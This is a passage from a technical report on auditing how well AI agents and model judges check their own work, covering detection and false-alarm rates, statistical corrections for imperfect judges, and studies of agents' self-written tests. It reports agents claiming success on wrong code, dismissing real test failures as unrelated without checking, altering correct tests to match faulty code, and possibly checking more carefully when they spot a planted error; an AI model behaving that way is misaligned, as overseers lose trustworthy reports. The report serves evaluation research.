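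Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A study of a test for bacterial infection compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with uninfected patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that the test detects 97% of infections and clears 97% of uninfected patients. In the general population the figures are 72% and 92%. If a tenth of a doctor's patients are infected, a positive result would be right 78% of the time according to the study's figures, but only 50% of the time according to the general-population figures. An auditor makes the equivalent mistake by using the right share of correct outputs in Bayes' rule but taking the detection and false-alarm rates from a set of blatant bugs and flawless functions.

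The effect also appears in real data. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) evaluated the same coronavirus antibody tests twice, first on 856 people from a population study and then without the 241 whose results on a reference test were borderline. Excluding those people raised one test's detection rate by nearly 10 percentage points and made the results resemble the manufacturers' figures.

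### The mix of difficulty and error types

Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend in error detection as problems got harder, but false alarms rose. Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own answer is more often wrong. The checker had made such a mistake in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems. An auditor who tests a checker on correct outputs from tasks easier than the agent's real work will therefore underestimate the false alarm rate.

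The type of error affects detection more directly. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), every model detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, all five reviewers found about 70% of the security bugs, but four found none of the performance bugs, such as a database query with no limit on its results.

Natural errors can also have the wrong mix if they come from the wrong tasks. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared the errors in code that models wrote for an artificial benchmark and for real projects. On the benchmark, 72% were failed assertions, where the code runs but gives a result that fails a test. In the real projects, the most common error, at 46–49%, was using an attribute that an object doesn't have, which normally crashes the program. A check that runs the code detects a crash much more easily than a wrong result.

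If the auditor knows the mix in real use, the detection rate can be reweighted:

detection rate in use = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …

Here w is each type's share of the errors that occur in use, and D is the detection rate for that type. Suppose a check detects 90% of crashes and 40% of wrong results. It would detect 65% of the errors in a test set with equal numbers of each, but if 80% of the errors in use are wrong results, its expected detection rate in use is 50%.

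This correction assumes that errors of one type are equally easy to detect wherever they come from, which is doubtful. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a test set of fabricated citations, some made by altering real ones and others found in published papers. The fabrications from published papers usually had several defects each, while the altered citations rarely did. The planted errors may therefore be harder to detect in this case, because each has fewer defects to notice.

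### Defects that nobody planted

The work in which an auditor plants an error may already contain others. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted security flaws in code from GitHub projects and assumed that the original code was sound. It acknowledges that it therefore counted any correct report of an older flaw as a false alarm. If the leave function also failed for requests that run into the next year, an audit that made the same assumption would penalise an agent for reporting this.

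*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) avoids this by counting correct reports of unlisted defects separately, as valid suggestions. Someone has to judge each extra report, but the separate count is informative. Comments from one commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, were useful 78.0% of the time, yet it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Its comments would help a developer improve the code, but its reviews would be a poor basis for accepting work.

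The opposite mistake is to count a correct output as an error. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly buggy modules worked the same as their correct counterparts and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six made up half of the apparent misses, so mislabelling 5% of the bugs had doubled the number of misses.

### Cases the checker has seen or can recognise

A checker trained on a published problem may have memorised the answer, which will not help it with new work. Pandit and colleagues took problems from recent olympiads and mostly chose ones that require a proof, so that knowing the final answer is not enough. Kim and colleagues put unique strings into their citations, since a model that reproduces one has probably memorised the test set. However, 109 of the 244 fabricated citations in their hidden test set are altered versions of entries that appear in correct form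 in the public data, which is a weakness. The simplest protection is to use unpublished tasks from the organisation's own work.

An agent can also recognise that an error was planted, and it might then check more carefully than it does in ordinary work. *Beyond Single Bugs* warns of sudden changes in style, and when Wu and colleagues asked language models to insert errors, the models often stated in the text that they were making a mistake. If the check runs in the original session, the history still shows the agent writing the correct line, so the auditor would have to rewrite the history too.

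An auditor can look for traces of editing by asking a separate model to sort edited outputs from unedited ones without judging whether they are correct. If that model does better than chance, the checker might also be able to tell them apart. Making harmless edits to some of the correct outputs, such as renaming a variable, also helps because signs of editing then no longer imply an error.

### Using both kinds of error

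The headline detection rate should come from natural errors, because only they are a sample of what the agent gets wrong. A sample of the agent's natural outputs also shows what share is correct, which a planted set can't do because the auditor chooses that share. Planted errors are useful where natural ones are too few. An agent may delete the wrong file only once in several thousand tasks, but the auditor can plant twenty such errors and see whether the check detects them. Because the auditor knows where each planted error is, these cases also show whether the check flags the right thing.

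Auditors should report the two detection rates separately. If a check detects 95% of planted errors and 60% of natural ones, the pooled rate could fall anywhere between, depending on how many of each the auditor included. Planting errors in tasks where the agent also made natural ones, as in Mahmud's comparison, makes the gap easier to interpret. A large gap then suggests that the check can detect mistakes in this kind of work but misses the ones this agent tends to make. Low rates on both suggest that the checker can't judge the work at all, so a better checker or a real test is more likely to help than a different prompt or a fresh session.

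## Finding out which outputs are really wrong

Every rate in an audit depends on labels, the auditor's record of whether each output is really correct. The leave function is easy to label because anyone can count the days from Monday to Friday. A change to a large program is much harder to label, and every labeling method mislabels some outputs. If the auditor labels a faulty output as correct, the audit records a false alarm when a self-check flags the fault and a correct result when it misses the fault.

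### Tests and proofs

The easiest way to label code as right or wrong is to run it on cases with known answers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes developer-written tests as necessary but insufficient, because a correct patch has to pass them but a wrong one may pass too. Some tests never run the changed code, and others run it but accept wrong behaviour that looks right. For example, a test that only requires the leave function to return a positive number would accept four days for Monday to Friday instead of five.

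*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two audits of SWE-bench, the collection that SWE-bench Verified comes from. In one, 12.75% of 251 patches were wrong but passed the tests. In the other, which covered three systems, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found flaws in about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test. They counted a patch as flawed if any input made it violate a formal description of the task, which is probably part of why their figure is higher.

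Errors of this size can badly distort an audit. Suppose 100 patches pass the tests and 25 of them are wrong. If a self-check flagged 15 of the wrong patches and none of the correct ones, an audit that treated every passing patch as correct would find a false-alarm rate of 15%.

A proof checker covers every input instead of a sample. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and the checker accepts only a valid proof that the program always does it. Ma and colleagues built specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. In one problem, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification required the plot's bounding box to contain every point and to touch the outermost point on each side.

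No proof can show that the specification matches what the user wanted. If the specification defines the length of a leave as the last date minus the first, the checker will certify the function that returns four. SWE-Proof has two more gaps. The verified program is a model of the Python code, not the code itself, and it relies on assumptions about the existing functions it calls. Ma and colleagues tested the model and the assumptions on large numbers of generated inputs, but couldn't prove either correct.

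When the agent wrote its own specifications, only 56% passed an audit. The exact pass rate is unclear, because the paper also reports failure rates of 51% for solved problems and 92% for unsolved ones, which would put it below half. Most of the failed specifications described only part of the required behaviour. Writing its own specification didn't help the agent solve more problems, but a correct specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%. An auditor who wants to use proofs as labels should therefore get the specification from someone other than the agent under audit.

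### Experts and lists of known errors

Experts can judge whether the work does what a person wanted, but they don't always agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two scientists independently rated 908 of these criticisms and agreed 85.8% of the time on whether the criticism was correct, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.28.

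The paper attributes the low kappa to the skewed data. The scientists accepted most criticisms, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, and an agreement measure less sensitive to this skew gave 0.82. But an audit has the same skew when most outputs are correct, and its detection rate depends on the few that are wrong. If both scientists rejected equally many criticisms, the published figures imply that when one rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only about a third of the time. Reviewers can therefore agree on most outputs and still often disagree about which ones are wrong.

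Some audits match the checker's findings to a list of known errors instead of asking experts about each case. As with planted errors, a correct finding that isn't on the list counts as a false alarm. In the same study, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, but the scientists judged 81.8% of these to be correct.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the human criticisms when the AI and human criticisms only had to be about the same part of the paper, but 46.3% when the criticisms themselves had to be the same. The stricter rule is better for a self-check that guides repairs.

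### Another model as judge

A model can label thousands of outputs at little cost, but it can mislabel many of them. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested three models as judges of patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw the problem and the patch but couldn't run the code, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that failed the tests, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66%. The three judges rejected between 10% and 22% of the patches that passed. A judge with tools might do better.

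The rates behind these medians vary widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's, and all three judges tended to accept more of the stronger agents' failed patches, even on the same problems. A judge may also apply a different standard from the auditor's. On a set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a habit that didn't affect the official score.

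Adding judges helps less than expected because models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent judges, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items.

### Correcting the judge's count

If the auditor knows how often a judge errs, it is possible to correct the judge's total without knowing which labels are wrong. The standard method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on disease screening. Here, sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the judge labels wrong, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it labels correct. Let r be the true share of wrong outputs. The judge's "wrong" labels include real errors and mistaken objections:

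observed rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms in r gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × r + (1 − specificity)

and solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

r = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a self-check has passed 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The judge labels 80 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the correct ones as wrong, so the observed error rate is 17%. The correction gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 10%, the true error rate. Without the correction, the auditor would report a pass reliability of 83% instead of 90%.

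The denominator is Youden's J for the judge, and a weak judge has a J close to zero. With 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity, J is 0.1 and the observed rate is 51%. The formula still gives 10% if the auditor knows both rates exactly. But if the auditor estimates specificity at 49%, the result is 0%, and at 51%, the result is 18%. Dividing by 0.1 makes small errors in the inputs about ten times as large.

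In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a fairly good judge, with a J of 0.6, and estimated its error rates from 200 simulated human labels. Over repeated evaluations, confidence intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, except where its two kinds of mistake cancelled out. The corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

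Even with the correction, a judge may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, the corrected estimate was no more precise than an average of the same number of human labels.

The correction also fails if the auditor measured the judge's error rates on a different agent. Li corrected scores for new versions of coding agents using the judge's error rates on the old versions, and the average error in the estimated difference between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate, but a correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's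 J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels to measure the judge's average error directly. The judge labels a large set of outputs, and people label a smaller random sample that the judge also labels:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge labels 17% of 1,000 passed outputs as wrong. In a separate random sample of 100 passed outputs, it labels 18 as wrong, while human reviewers label 11 as wrong. The judge's rate is seven points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate of the error rate among passed outputs is 17 − 7 = 10%.

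A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the value that makes the estimate most precise. For n outputs in the large set, m in the sample and an observed rate q, it is

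λ = n/(n + m) × r(1 − r)J / [q(1 − q)]

In the example, λ is about 0.4, so the estimate is 11 + 0.4 × (17 − 18) = 10.6%. As the judge gets weaker, J and λ approach zero and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes unstable. Even with unlimited machine labels, combining this judge with 100 human labels would be only about as precise as using 145 human labels alone, and the weak judge described above would add almost nothing.

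Chen and colleagues tested these methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using the votes on a random tenth of the comparisons as the human labels. Across 1,000 random splits, the coverage of nominal 90% intervals based on raw judge scores ranged from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and the pair of models. PPI++ coverage stayed close to 90%, with intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true value, but they were almost uninformative at 76 to 96 points wide.

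PPI++ can still fail with a poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points, about three times the real difference, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Li found that it also needs enough human labels. On web tasks labelled by experts, its 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time with 20 labelled tasks and 94.1% with 80. With 80 tasks, using the judge narrowed the intervals by 13% on the web tasks but only 5% on the coding problems.

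### Certifying that few passed outputs are wrong

Sometimes the auditor only has to decide whether an agent's error rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate how often the judge would flag outputs as wrong if the agent's error rate were exactly at the limit. They then lower that rate to set the passing threshold, which allows for uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. The method is meant to keep the chance of certifying an agent that exceeds the limit near a chosen level, such as 5%.

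Suppose an audit requires that fewer than 10% of passed outputs be wrong. If exactly 10% were wrong, the judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would object to 17% of them all, so the converted limit is 17%. If the judge labels 10,000 outputs and the auditor knows the judge's error rates exactly, the agent passes if the judge objects to fewer than 16.4%. But if the auditor estimated those rates from 100 human labels, including 10 wrong outputs, the threshold falls to 11.8%. The judge would object to 10% of the outputs even if they were all correct, so an agent would have a better than even chance of passing only if its true error rate were below about 2.6%.

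Using the 100 human labels alone, an agent could have up to five errors among the labeled outputs and still be certified. Adding the 10,000 machine labels makes certification harder in this case. Feng and colleagues found that their method beats human labels alone only when the judge is good enough, and that tests based on PPI usually outperform it.

### When the judge misses the same errors

All the corrections above estimate how many outputs are wrong. A detection rate also depends on which wrong outputs the self-check caught, which is a problem if the judge and the self-check tend to miss the same ones. Suppose an agent produces 200 wrong outputs. The judge misses 40 of them, and the self-check misses the same 40 but catches 100 of the other 160.

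| Wrong outputs | Self-check flags | Self-check passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge labels wrong | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Judge labels correct | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The audit reports a detection rate of 100/160, or 62.5%, but the true rate is 100/200, or 50%. The audit also overstates pass reliability. If there are 800 more outputs that are correct, and the judge labels them all correctly while the self-check passes 720 of them, the audit reports a pass reliability of 92.7% when the true figure is 87.8%.

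If the judge had missed 40 errors at random, the self-check would have caught about 20 of those and 80 of the 160 the judge found, so the audit would have reported the correct 50%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't fix this. The judge's overall sensitivity is 80%, so the correction correctly raises the total from 160 labelled errors to 200. But applying the same 80% to each column raises flagged errors from 100 to 125 and passed errors from 60 to 75, and 125/200 is again 62.5%. The judge's sensitivity is actually 100% on the errors that the self-check flagged and 60% on those it passed. Using one figure for both assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether an output is correct, the self-check's verdict doesn't help predict the judge's.

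That assumption is doubtful when both are language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that judges overrate weaker models by marking wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves.

Medical researchers know this problem well. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example of a test that detects 80% of cases, evaluated against a reference test that detects only half. The evaluation gives the correct figure of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if the errors have a correlation of 0.4 among people who have the disease. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated several standard corrections and found that all of them performed poorly when the errors were dependent.

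Labeling outputs with a different method from the self-check's can help. If the self-check only rereads the code, independent tests are likely to expose errors it misses. If the self-check runs tests, the official tests may leave out the same unusual inputs as its own, so an expert who reads the code may find more errors.

The more dependable remedy is to have people label random samples of both the passed and the flagged outputs. In the example, the self-check passed 820 outputs and flagged 180. Sampling a quarter of each group would give 205 passed and 45 flagged outputs, with about 25 errors in each sample. Multiplying by four gives 100 errors among the passed outputs and 100 among the flagged ones. Half of the errors were therefore flagged, which is the correct detection rate of 50%.

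The auditor can still use the judge by applying PPI separately to the two groups. Among the passed outputs, the judge labels 60 of 820 as wrong, or 7.3%. In the sample of 205, it would label about 15 as wrong, while people find 25 errors. That gap of 10 in 205 adds 4.9 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 12.2%, or 100 errors. This works even though the judge and the self-check share mistakes, because PPI makes no assumption about why the judge errs.

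Reviewers will never find the 40 errors that both the judge and the self-check missed if, to save work, they are sent only the cases where the two disagree.

### Labelling only what was flagged

A similar problem arises when people examine only the outputs that the self-check flagged. This happens easily, because people tend to investigate reported bugs but not reports of success. In the example, reviewers would find 100 real errors and 80 false alarms. They would miss the 100 errors that passed the self-check, so the detection rate would appear to be 100%.

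In medicine this is called partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only when the result is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, leaving negative results unverified makes a test seem to detect more disease and raise more false alarms than it really does.

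The false-alarm rate is inflated because the count leaves out people the test correctly cleared. If the auditor had labelled all 180 flagged outputs but only 82 of the passed ones, and calculated the rates directly from those labels, 80 of about 152 correct outputs would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate would appear to be 53%, when it is really 10%.

The usual remedy is to scale up each group according to the share that was labelled, as with the samples above. But the result is unreliable if the auditor finds few errors among the passed outputs. In a sample of 41 passed outputs, each error represents 20 errors among all passed outputs, and the auditor should expect to find about five. Finding three would give an estimated detection rate of 63%, and finding none would give 100%. Human labels are therefore often more useful for checking passed outputs than for confirming more flagged ones.

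Labelling flagged outputs with one method and passed outputs with another causes a related bias. If experts examine the outputs the self-check flagged, but the official tests are used to label those it passed, any error that both the self-check and the tests miss counts as a correct pass. Labellers should use the same method for both groups, without seeing the self-check's result.

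## Checks that agents run during a task

When a model reviews a finished output, the auditor has both the output and the verdict, but when an agent checks its work partway through a task, the auditor has only a long record of commands and their results. The agent may test a first version, edit three files, test again and finish without stating a verdict, by which time the first version no longer exists. The auditor has to find each check in the record, work out what the agent concluded from it, and rebuild the work as it was when the check ran.

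### Rebuilding what the agent checked

The September 2026 terminal study by Luo and colleagues shows how to locate an agent's first complete solution, the earliest state of the computer that someone could submit for grading. Ten agents attempted every task in TerminalBench2.1 three times, which gave 2,669 usable records. Three language models independently searched each record for the first complete solution. A complete solution can be wrong, but a plan or a half-written program doesn't count. The agent's announcement that it has finished is a poor guide to when it first had a complete solution, because the announcement may come after several rounds of testing and repair.

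The annotating models had to name the exact command that completed the solution. Agents often send several commands at once. If the first writes a program and the second runs it, the solution is complete after the first command and before the second.

Next, the annotators classified the first round of checks, which runs from the first command that gathers evidence about the solution to the last one before the agent changes anything in response. They labelled each round as an error, a pass or no usable result, based on what the commands printed and without seeing the official grade. One clear sign of a defect made the whole round an error, even if other checks succeeded. A narrow check that succeeded counted as a pass, such as when a task asked for a report with correct totals and the agent only confirmed that the file existed.

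Luo and colleagues then replayed each run in a clean environment up to the chosen command. They compared the official grade of the result with the annotators' label to sort each run into one of the four outcomes.

The study's rates for starting a check (99.53%), detecting errors (61.43%) and repairing them (49.36%) come from these steps. The checks also passed 90.25% of the correct solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. Pass reliability, the share of passed solutions that were correct, was only 51.52%, ranging from 30% for Qwen3.5-9B to 67% for Claude Opus 4.8. A pass was still some evidence that a solution was correct, since only 32% of the first solutions were. The agents differed most in repair, with rates ranging from 24% of detected errors for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2.

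### What the replays and annotations may distort

Failed replays could barely change the detection rate in this study. Luo and colleagues left out the 51 of 2,549 attempts that gave no valid grade. Even if all 51 had been wrong solutions that passed the check, the detection rate would fall by less than two percentage points.

A replay that finishes normally but produces a different state is harder to notice. This can happen when a recorded command trains a small model from a random starting point or depends on how fast another program responds. An auditor can test for it by replaying some runs to the end and comparing their grades with the original grades.

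The annotations are less certain. On 20 runs whose labels people had corrected, the three annotating models were right 77% to 87% of the time. The final labels should be more accurate, because at least two of the three models agreed on them in 96% of runs. But even a small share of mistakes can matter for a rate near zero. The agents flagged about nine in every 100 correct solutions, so if the annotators misread one clean check in 20, about half of those false alarms would be labelling mistakes. The detection rate is less affected because it is near the middle of the scale, where mistakes in the two directions largely cancel out.

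The test on 20 runs also didn't measure whether the annotators had correctly marked where the first complete solution appeared, and all three marked the same place in only 74% of runs. If they mark it too late, after a repair, an error that the agent detected is counted as a correct pass. If they mark it too early, the evaluator grades unfinished work, and the agent appears to have missed an error in something it was still writing.

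The published rates suggest that some of this happened, or that later checks found many errors that the first round had missed. In 100 runs by GPT-5.5, about 49 first solutions were correct. The first round of checks exposed about 25 of the 51 wrong ones, and the agent repaired 19 of those. Those repairs would bring the total to 68 correct solutions, but GPT-5.5 finished with 79, so it must have corrected at least ten solutions in which the first round had exposed no error. The same calculation gives about 17 such corrections for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and almost none for Qwen3.5-9B.

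The strongest agents' low detection rates therefore apply to their first round of checks and understate how many errors those agents eventually fix. An audit meant for users should also classify the last round, because the agent's final report is based on it.

### Training agents to check their own attempts

Luo and colleagues also used the first complete solution as a starting point for training. A small "student" model worked until it had a complete solution, and a stronger "teacher", GLM-5.2, then took over the same session. They gave the teacher temporary instructions to check the solution against the original request, repair any defect and check again, without taking the expected result from the program under test. They kept only the runs that ended in a correct solution, deleted the temporary instructions, and trained the student to imitate the teacher's part.

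The baseline was the usual method, in which the student imitates the teacher's complete runs and so learns to check the teacher's attempts instead of its own.

| Share of TerminalBench2.1 tasks solved | Before training | Imitating complete teacher runs | Imitating the teacher's checks of student attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
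| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The gains are large, but only part of them comes from corrections made after the first solution. On average, the share of correct first solutions rose by 5.5 points and the net number of later corrections by 7.2. The second figure depends on both finding and fixing errors, so the students may have become better at fixing errors without noticing many more of them.

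In a smaller comparison, Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3% of tasks after learning from checks of its own attempts and 29.2% after learning from checks of the teacher's attempts. This fits the idea that a model needs training on the kinds of errors it makes, but the difference could partly be chance because the comparison used three runs of 89 tasks.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In programming, most checks are tests that the agent wrote or chose. In *FEATUREARC* (October 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues examined the last test result before an agent moved on. They split the development of 73 software features from real projects into two to ten stages each. An agent received one stage at a time, built on its own earlier code in a single session, and never saw its results on the hidden tests. The ten agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

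Of the stages that ended on a passing self-test, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The rate was 50.4% over all stages, and 45.2% for stages that ended on a failing self-test. The published counts can be converted to this report's usual terms:

| Last self-test result | Stages that passed the hidden tests (1,326) | Stages that failed them (1,304) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | 77% | 70% |
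| Failing | 13% | 15% |
| None or unclear | 10% | 14% |

If a failing self-test counts as an objection, the detection rate is 15% and the false-alarm rate is 13%. The tests may still have helped while the agents were working. Agents usually keep repairing their code until their tests pass, so the errors left at the end are mostly ones those tests couldn't find.

In the study, only 24.5% of passing self-tests were right when the agent had failed the previous stage, compared with 71.3% when it had passed. Most of this difference comes from the code itself, because agents passed only 22.6% of all stages that followed a failure and 70.2% of those that followed a success. In both situations, a passing self-test raised the likelihood that the stage was correct by only one or two percentage points.

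Cuadron and Gupta (2026) report the same pattern in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* for work that agents mostly get right. In their November 2026 study, they gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request began in a fresh session with the code left by the previous one. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for that request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. A passing run came before 59% of the wrong submissions and, calculating from these figures, about 61% of the correct ones.

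An auditor who reported only pass reliability would score the self-tests at 53% in the first study and 92% in the second, although the tests gave the user almost no information in either.

Undetected errors are harmful in long tasks because later work builds on them. In FeatureArc, agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests on two versions of the code. The models failed 22% to 29% of the time on code with an undetected error and 6% to 14% of the time on the developers' own code, although for Claude Fable 5 the difference could be due to chance. In the full benchmark, telling agents only that verification had failed and giving them one attempt at repair raised the average share of chains completed from 51% to 59%, so the agents could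 evidently fix some of these errors once they knew that something was wrong.

### Running the tests on known programs

Auditors can also test a suite outside the session in which the agent wrote it. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a specification alone. They then ran each model's tests on a correct program by the project's developers and on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request.

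| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed a wrong program | Projects with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

GLM-5.2's test suites seem best at finding errors, but they rejected the correct program more than half the time. The figures for wrong programs come from very few projects, and the 95% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 1% to 29%.

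These conditions were harsher than ordinary work, in which an agent can run its tests and correct them. In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models revised their tests and code together for up to ten rounds. The tests became more likely to pass on a correct program and better at detecting faults. But an agent that revises both can also change a correct test to match wrong code, so the session can show a passing test whether the code is right or wrong.

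### Omissions, misreadings and dismissed failures

A self-written test can miss an error because it doesn't cover the requirement that the code breaks. Cuadron and Gupta describe a case in which GPT-5.6 added three markers that register a Python function as a command, each of which worked alone. The next request asked for all three to work together on one function. In a fresh session, GPT-5.6 considered whether to preserve the standalone behaviour and concluded that there was no earlier contract to keep, because the markers came from the latest change. It rewrote two of the markers so that they no longer worked alone, tested the combined form, and reported success.

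This kind of omission is common. In 38.5% of the first failures in a chain, the agent's code passed every hidden test for the new request but broke something that had worked before.

A test can also examine the right requirement but expect the wrong result, as when the agent tests its leave function on Monday to Friday and expects four days instead of five. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages that failed the hidden tests even though the agent's tests touched every acceptance criterion, its last self-test passed, and no failed stage came immediately before. They attribute 54% of these failures to wrong logic or a misread specification and 24% to a missed case or partial implementation, so tests that touch every criterion can still leave out cases.

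The hidden tests might have been unfair, so one of the researchers examined 60 of these stages at random. The first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet was stated explicitly in the specifications for 34 stages, followed from the specifications for 12, and followed from the starting code for 14.

Writing the tests before the code gives someone a chance to notice that the agent has misread the specification, though it doesn't prevent the misreading. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 derived tests for ten Linux utilities from their manuals before writing the programs, and a person settled the points that the manuals left unclear. Under fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input to make it crash or hang, the programs were typically as reliable as the versions written by people. Fuzz testing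 doesn't check whether the output is right, however, so a misread manual could have gone unnoticed.

Finally, an agent can dismiss a test failure that reveals a real error. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended on a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated or pre-existing. It confirmed this in only 23 of those 321 stages, by running the same test on the stage's starting code. Some of the other dismissals were probably right, since 45% of the stages that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden tests. But the agent had written most of the starting code, so a pre-existing failure might well have been its own earlier mistake.

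Cuadron and Gupta looked for the same behaviour in 300 wrong submissions by five models. In at least 43, a test that failed in the hidden grading had already failed the last time it appeared in the agent's test output. The true number is probably higher, because agents often print only a summary of their results.

### Using seeded faults to tell them apart

A seeded fault is an error deliberately added to a program to audit a test. The auditor runs the agent's test on a correct program and on a copy that breaks one requirement, such as the leave function without its "+ 1".

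| What the agent's test requires | Correct function (gives 5) | Faulty copy (gives 4) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error message if the end date is before the start date | Passes | Passes | The test omits this requirement |
| Monday to Friday gives 4 | Fails | Passes | The test contains the misreading |
| Monday to Friday gives 5 | Passes | Fails | The test is sound |
| Any result from a function with the wrong name | Fails | Fails | The test is broken |

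If the test is sound but the agent still reported success on wrong code, the agent either never ran the test on the final version or saw the failure and dismissed it. The auditor has to read the session record to find out which.

Seeded faults also expose gaps in an agent's tests when its code is correct. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services five times each: one for documents and payments, one for room booking, and one for equipment loans. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests. The researchers then ran the agent's own tests on 46 faulty versions of the services. Each contained one small edit that a basic set of tests missed and the hidden tests caught. Two models with no other role in the study wrote the faults for booking and loans, so the researchers could not have tailored those faults to their hypothesis.

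The agent's tests caught 85.1% of the faults. One of the faults they missed concerned a code that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request, so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification ties this code to the user. The agent's program did so in every run, but its tests didn't include a case with the same user in a new session. When a seeded fault tied the code to the session instead, all of the agent's tests still passed. A later change could therefore have introduced the same fault without any test failing.

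Tests by the same model in a fresh session caught 95.4%. They did better than the original agent's tests on 11 of the 46 faults and worse on one (p = 0.006). Besides the fresh session, the second tester had help that the original agent did not. It worked in two phases, first from the specification and then with the code, and it could write more tests after seeing up to six faulty versions that its tests had missed. With the specification alone, it caught 90.6%. GPT-5.5 caught 85.1% with both phases, but it was the only model from another provider, so the study can't show whether the provider or the model's ability explains the result.

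The study also shows why the auditor should run every test on the correct program first. The researchers' software called each test without its arguments, so some valid tests crashed on every program, including the correct one. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 fresh testers' tests that had seemed to require the wrong behaviour. The researchers learned of it when the building agent refused to change its code and explained why the tests were crashing.

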